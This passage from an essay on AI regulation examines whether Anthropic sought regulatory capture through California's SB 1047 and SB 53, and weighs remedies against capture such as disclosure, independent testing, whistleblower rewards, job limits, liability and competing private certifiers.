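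Amodei's description of the bills is mostly accurate. The August post's claim that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below their thresholds is slightly overstated, because SB 53 still requires basic reporting from small frontier developers. But a company trying to overload start-ups with paperwork would hardly have proposed exempting them from the expensive requirements.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation is also hard to defend. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Anthropic gave it even qualified support. The US Senate later voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year ban on state AI laws, so opposition to the ban went far beyond one company.

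The clearest sign of Anthropic bending a bill towards its own interests is the set of changes it sought to SB 1047's provisions on enforcement, incident reports and whistleblowers. These changes would have weakened the law, which is the opposite of what Sacks's charge of a plot against start-ups implies. Anthropic may have been right about them, but anyone who suspects capture should look at them first.

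The exemptions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motive, because its most serious American competitors are far too large to benefit from them. A duty that Anthropic already meets could still cost OpenAI or Google more than Anthropic, but on the earlier cost estimates, a disclosure law would burden companies of that size very little.

Sacks has a stronger case against Anthropic's later proposals for federal testing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes an essay in which Amodei called for government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The newspaper argues that only wealthy companies could afford the tests. Testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, so that argument is weak, but the power to block a release is close to a licensing requirement, and delays can keep newcomers out. Amodei replies that the tests would be more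 rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them, which would favour challengers. Whether challengers would benefit depends on where officials set the threshold and how often they change it.

Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour rules. The example shows that regulation need not end competition, though Kahn concedes that large chains probably comply more easily. It is less reassuring about frontier AI, which has only a handful of competitors to begin with.

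The accusers have interests too. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, and investors in start-ups generally gain from light rules and cheap open models. In October 2025 he also worked for an administration that wanted to override state AI laws. Each side's interests are a reason to check its claims, but they don't make those claims wrong. So far Sacks has shown that Anthropic wanted to influence policy, which Anthropic does not deny. To prove capture, he would still have to identify a provision that harms the public and show that Anthropic caused it.

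### Making information harder to hide

A government can weaken the incentives for capture without determining anyone's motives. Moss and Carpenter argue that some agencies have resisted industry better than others, so it should be possible to learn from the ones that succeeded.

Disclosure requirements make it harder for companies to profit from officials' ignorance, and they help most when someone publicises what companies disclose. The US Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 over the chemical industry's vehement objections, just after news spread across the country about Love Canal, a neighbourhood contaminated by buried chemicals. A study of the early 20th century found that legislators were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after an investigative article on the issue being voted on.

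Disclosure takes up companies' staff time and can help attackers. Companies can also weaken disclosure by choosing what to include, as AI developers do with their safety frameworks, or by dominating public consultations on the rules. Susan Webb Yackee's study of the US Department of Transportation suggests that comments from state and local officials may offset those from business, because these officials have expertise but do not work for the industry.

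Outside testing gives a regulator evidence that does not come from the developer, and Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Its main drawback is probably delay. Suppose a testing centre can evaluate 40 models a year and developers submit 50. After two years, 20 models are waiting, and a newly submitted model has to wait six months. Established developers can keep selling their existing models while they wait, so they might gain from an underfunded centre. Letting developers release any model still untested after a deadline would remove that advantage, but it would give every developer a reason to want the centre understaffed.

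A tester with legal power could also abuse it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a strong regulator might use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities for other purposes, demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. Publishing the criteria for blocking a model and allowing appeals to a court would make such abuse harder, though both would slow the process.

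Whistleblower protection helps bring out facts that a company leaves out of its reports and that testers never see. An American law also rewards people who expose fraud against the government with a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. Cases that whistleblowers started have produced most of the money recovered under that law in recent decades.

The same reward would be a weaker incentive under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. An employee could receive at most $300,000 per violation, which may be much less than their shares in the company are worth. Larger rewards would attract more reports, including mistaken ones, and some reports could expose security secrets. Companies can also weaken whistleblower laws by lobbying to narrow the kinds of reports they protect.

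### Independent expertise

A regulator that can pay for its own experts depends less on the industry's. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies, including the FDA, with the agency that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had been much more independent of the industries they regulated, which he attributed partly to the scientific expertise they had built up. The comparison is suggestive, but gun dealers and drug companies differ in many other ways.

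Britain's testing institute has shown that a government can recruit such experts in AI. Representative Obernolte thinks its American counterpart needs $100 million a year. Even that is a small sum for a government, but the source of the money affects the agency's independence. The FDA, for example, charges drug companies fees to review their products. Wallach reports that Carpenter sees some merit in the argument that relying on these fees has let the industry shape the debate about drug regulation, leading to hurried and lax reviews.

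New York requires large developers to pay for its AI oversight office. This is safer than relying on voluntary payments, but the companies may still come to think of the office as a service they have bought. Funding the office through general taxation avoids this problem but exposes it to budget cuts, which developers can lobby for.

Outside academics can also supply expertise. James Kwak recommends academic advisory boards, as well as "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. But academics have their own interests. Luigi Zingales argues that economists lean towards business partly because they want companies' data and board seats. AI researchers who need access to a developer's unreleased models are in a similar position.

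### Jobs after government

Limits on moving between government and industry make it more expensive for a company to reward an official. In the earlier example, a developer with low safety costs could offer officials favours worth about $17 million to hide those costs, assuming each dollar's worth of favours cost the developer $1.40. If a ban on later jobs and consultancies raised that cost to $4, the developer could offer favours worth only $6 million.

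In 2011 a member of the US Federal Communications Commission left to become a vice-president at Comcast, a company the commission regulates. Just over a year earlier, she had cast a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that favoured the industry. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible but unproven in this case. A waiting period before officials can take such jobs would reduce both the temptation to favour the industry and the suspicion that they did.

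The drawback would be serious in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI, and Anthropic has since announced that he will become its first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he shaped the group's advice with a future employer in mind. A rule against taking such a job would have prevented any doubt about this, but might also have made experts like him less willing to serve.

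Nolan McCarty suggests that agencies in complex fields create career paths outside the industry. For AI, this could mean well-paid senior technical posts in government and universities. Companies might still get around a ban on hiring officials by offering them research grants or consulting work, or by hiring their former colleagues.

### Thresholds and liability

Size thresholds exempt small companies from a rule's costs, so an established company gains much less from using the rule to exclude rivals. Small firms seem to need this protection. In 1987, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace safety and environmental rules had burdened small firms more than large ones. They concluded that large firms were using regulation to hurt rivals, but Carpenter and Moss object that the pattern alone does not prove what anyone intended.

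A threshold also exempts small developers whose models are dangerous, and it can quickly become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that many thresholds based on training would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. It recommends regulating companies instead of individual models, as the revenue thresholds in California and New York partly do. Companies can still lobby over where the threshold is set. A company just above it has a strong reason to get it raised, and one far above it may want it lowered to cover its competitors.

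Liability for harm reduces what a developer gains from weak rules by making it pay for more of the harm its models cause. It also leaves many decisions to courts, which may be harder to capture than an agency that deals with the same few companies every day.

Ball, who wrote the *Framework*, describes problems that liability has caused in other industries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about court awards made it hard for makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, day-care providers and local governments to buy insurance. Only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under a government scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers may also pursue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest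 company to sue, even if it bore little of the blame.

Companies can weaken liability by lobbying for caps on damages or for shields like the one proposed in Illinois. They can also weaken it through regulation, because many American states protect companies from some claims if their products met federal standards. If a similar law covered AI, a weak federal standard would also limit what victims could recover, giving developers a second reason to influence the standard.

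### Private certifiers that compete for clients

Ball proposes instead that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to an annual audit. In return, it would be immune from injury suits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects specialised private bodies to understand developers better than a government agency would, and expects competition between them to keep costs down.

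But a certifier competing for developers' business has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest ratings later failed.

As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the immunity of every developer it had certified. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $20 million a year, and losing immunity would cost the developer $100 million. The developer would choose the lenient certifier unless doing so raised the annual chance of revocation by more than 20 percentage points, which is a lot for a penalty the commission means to reserve for serious misconduct.

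The threat of revoking a certifier's licence may also become less credible as the certifier grows. If one body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. A commission might hesitate to do this, and developers could protect themselves by choosing the same certifier as everyone else.

*Both eyes open* (2023) accepts that companies might reward private regulators for approvals, and that the gains from being first to market could exceed any incentive the government offers. It warns that a captured scheme could be worse than none, because it would reassure officials who ought to act. It still suggests that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a single public one, though it does not model this.

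Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made a similar case in 1999 for dividing an industry among several public regulators. Each regulator would know less, so colluding with them would be more expensive for a company. But Moss and Carpenter point out that McCarty's work suggests this could backfire in a complex industry by spreading scarce expertise too thinly. AI regulators already struggle to hire enough specialists to staff one good laboratory.

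A government could instead assign a certifier to each developer and pay it from a common fund. Certifiers would then have no reason to please their clients, but much of the competition Ball wants would disappear. Amodei has backed another proposal, from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brokers cannot choose a more lenient regulator in its place, but the industry funds it, and a single organisation could favour its largest members.

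Ball also discloses that a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark was a major inspiration for the proposal. Clark is the Anthropic founder whose post provoked Sacks, and the scheme would cover Anthropic. This does not count against the idea, but Anthropic should not choose which certifiers get a licence.

### Are the remedies enough?

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. It also criticises several proposals for preventing capture, which a summary of the paper describes as insufficient or inadequately developed. Metcalf is concerned with powerful organisations that use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, so the argument applies best to rules that exclude competitors.

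None of the remedies above would prevent capture completely. They could still make a rule worth having. Moss and Carpenter express the difference between weak and strong capture in a simple formula. Leaving aside any minimum gain that society might demand, a rule is worth keeping if

**benefit − ordinary cost − loss from capture > 0**

Suppose a safety rule would prevent $300 million of harm at a cost of $200 million, but capture reduces its value by $130 million. The public is then $30 million worse off than with no rule, so this is strong capture. If remedies costing $10 million cut the loss from capture to $60 million, the public is $30 million better off than with no rule, even though almost half of the loss from capture remains.

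For AI rules, nobody has reliable figures to put into the formula. The US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews cost-benefit analyses from many agencies, and Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz think it is hard to capture because it deals with many industries. They want it to review agencies' failures to act as well as their new rules, which would help against companies that want no rule at all. But the office would still need to know what AI safety measures cost, and developers would supply many of the estimates.

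The potential harm from capture also depends on how much power a rule gives officials. A captured disclosure law may produce useless reports that cost a frontier developer little, while a captured licensing system could keep a safer competitor off the market for years. Metcalf's doubts are therefore a stronger reason to delay licensing than disclosure until independent testers, courts and funding are in place.
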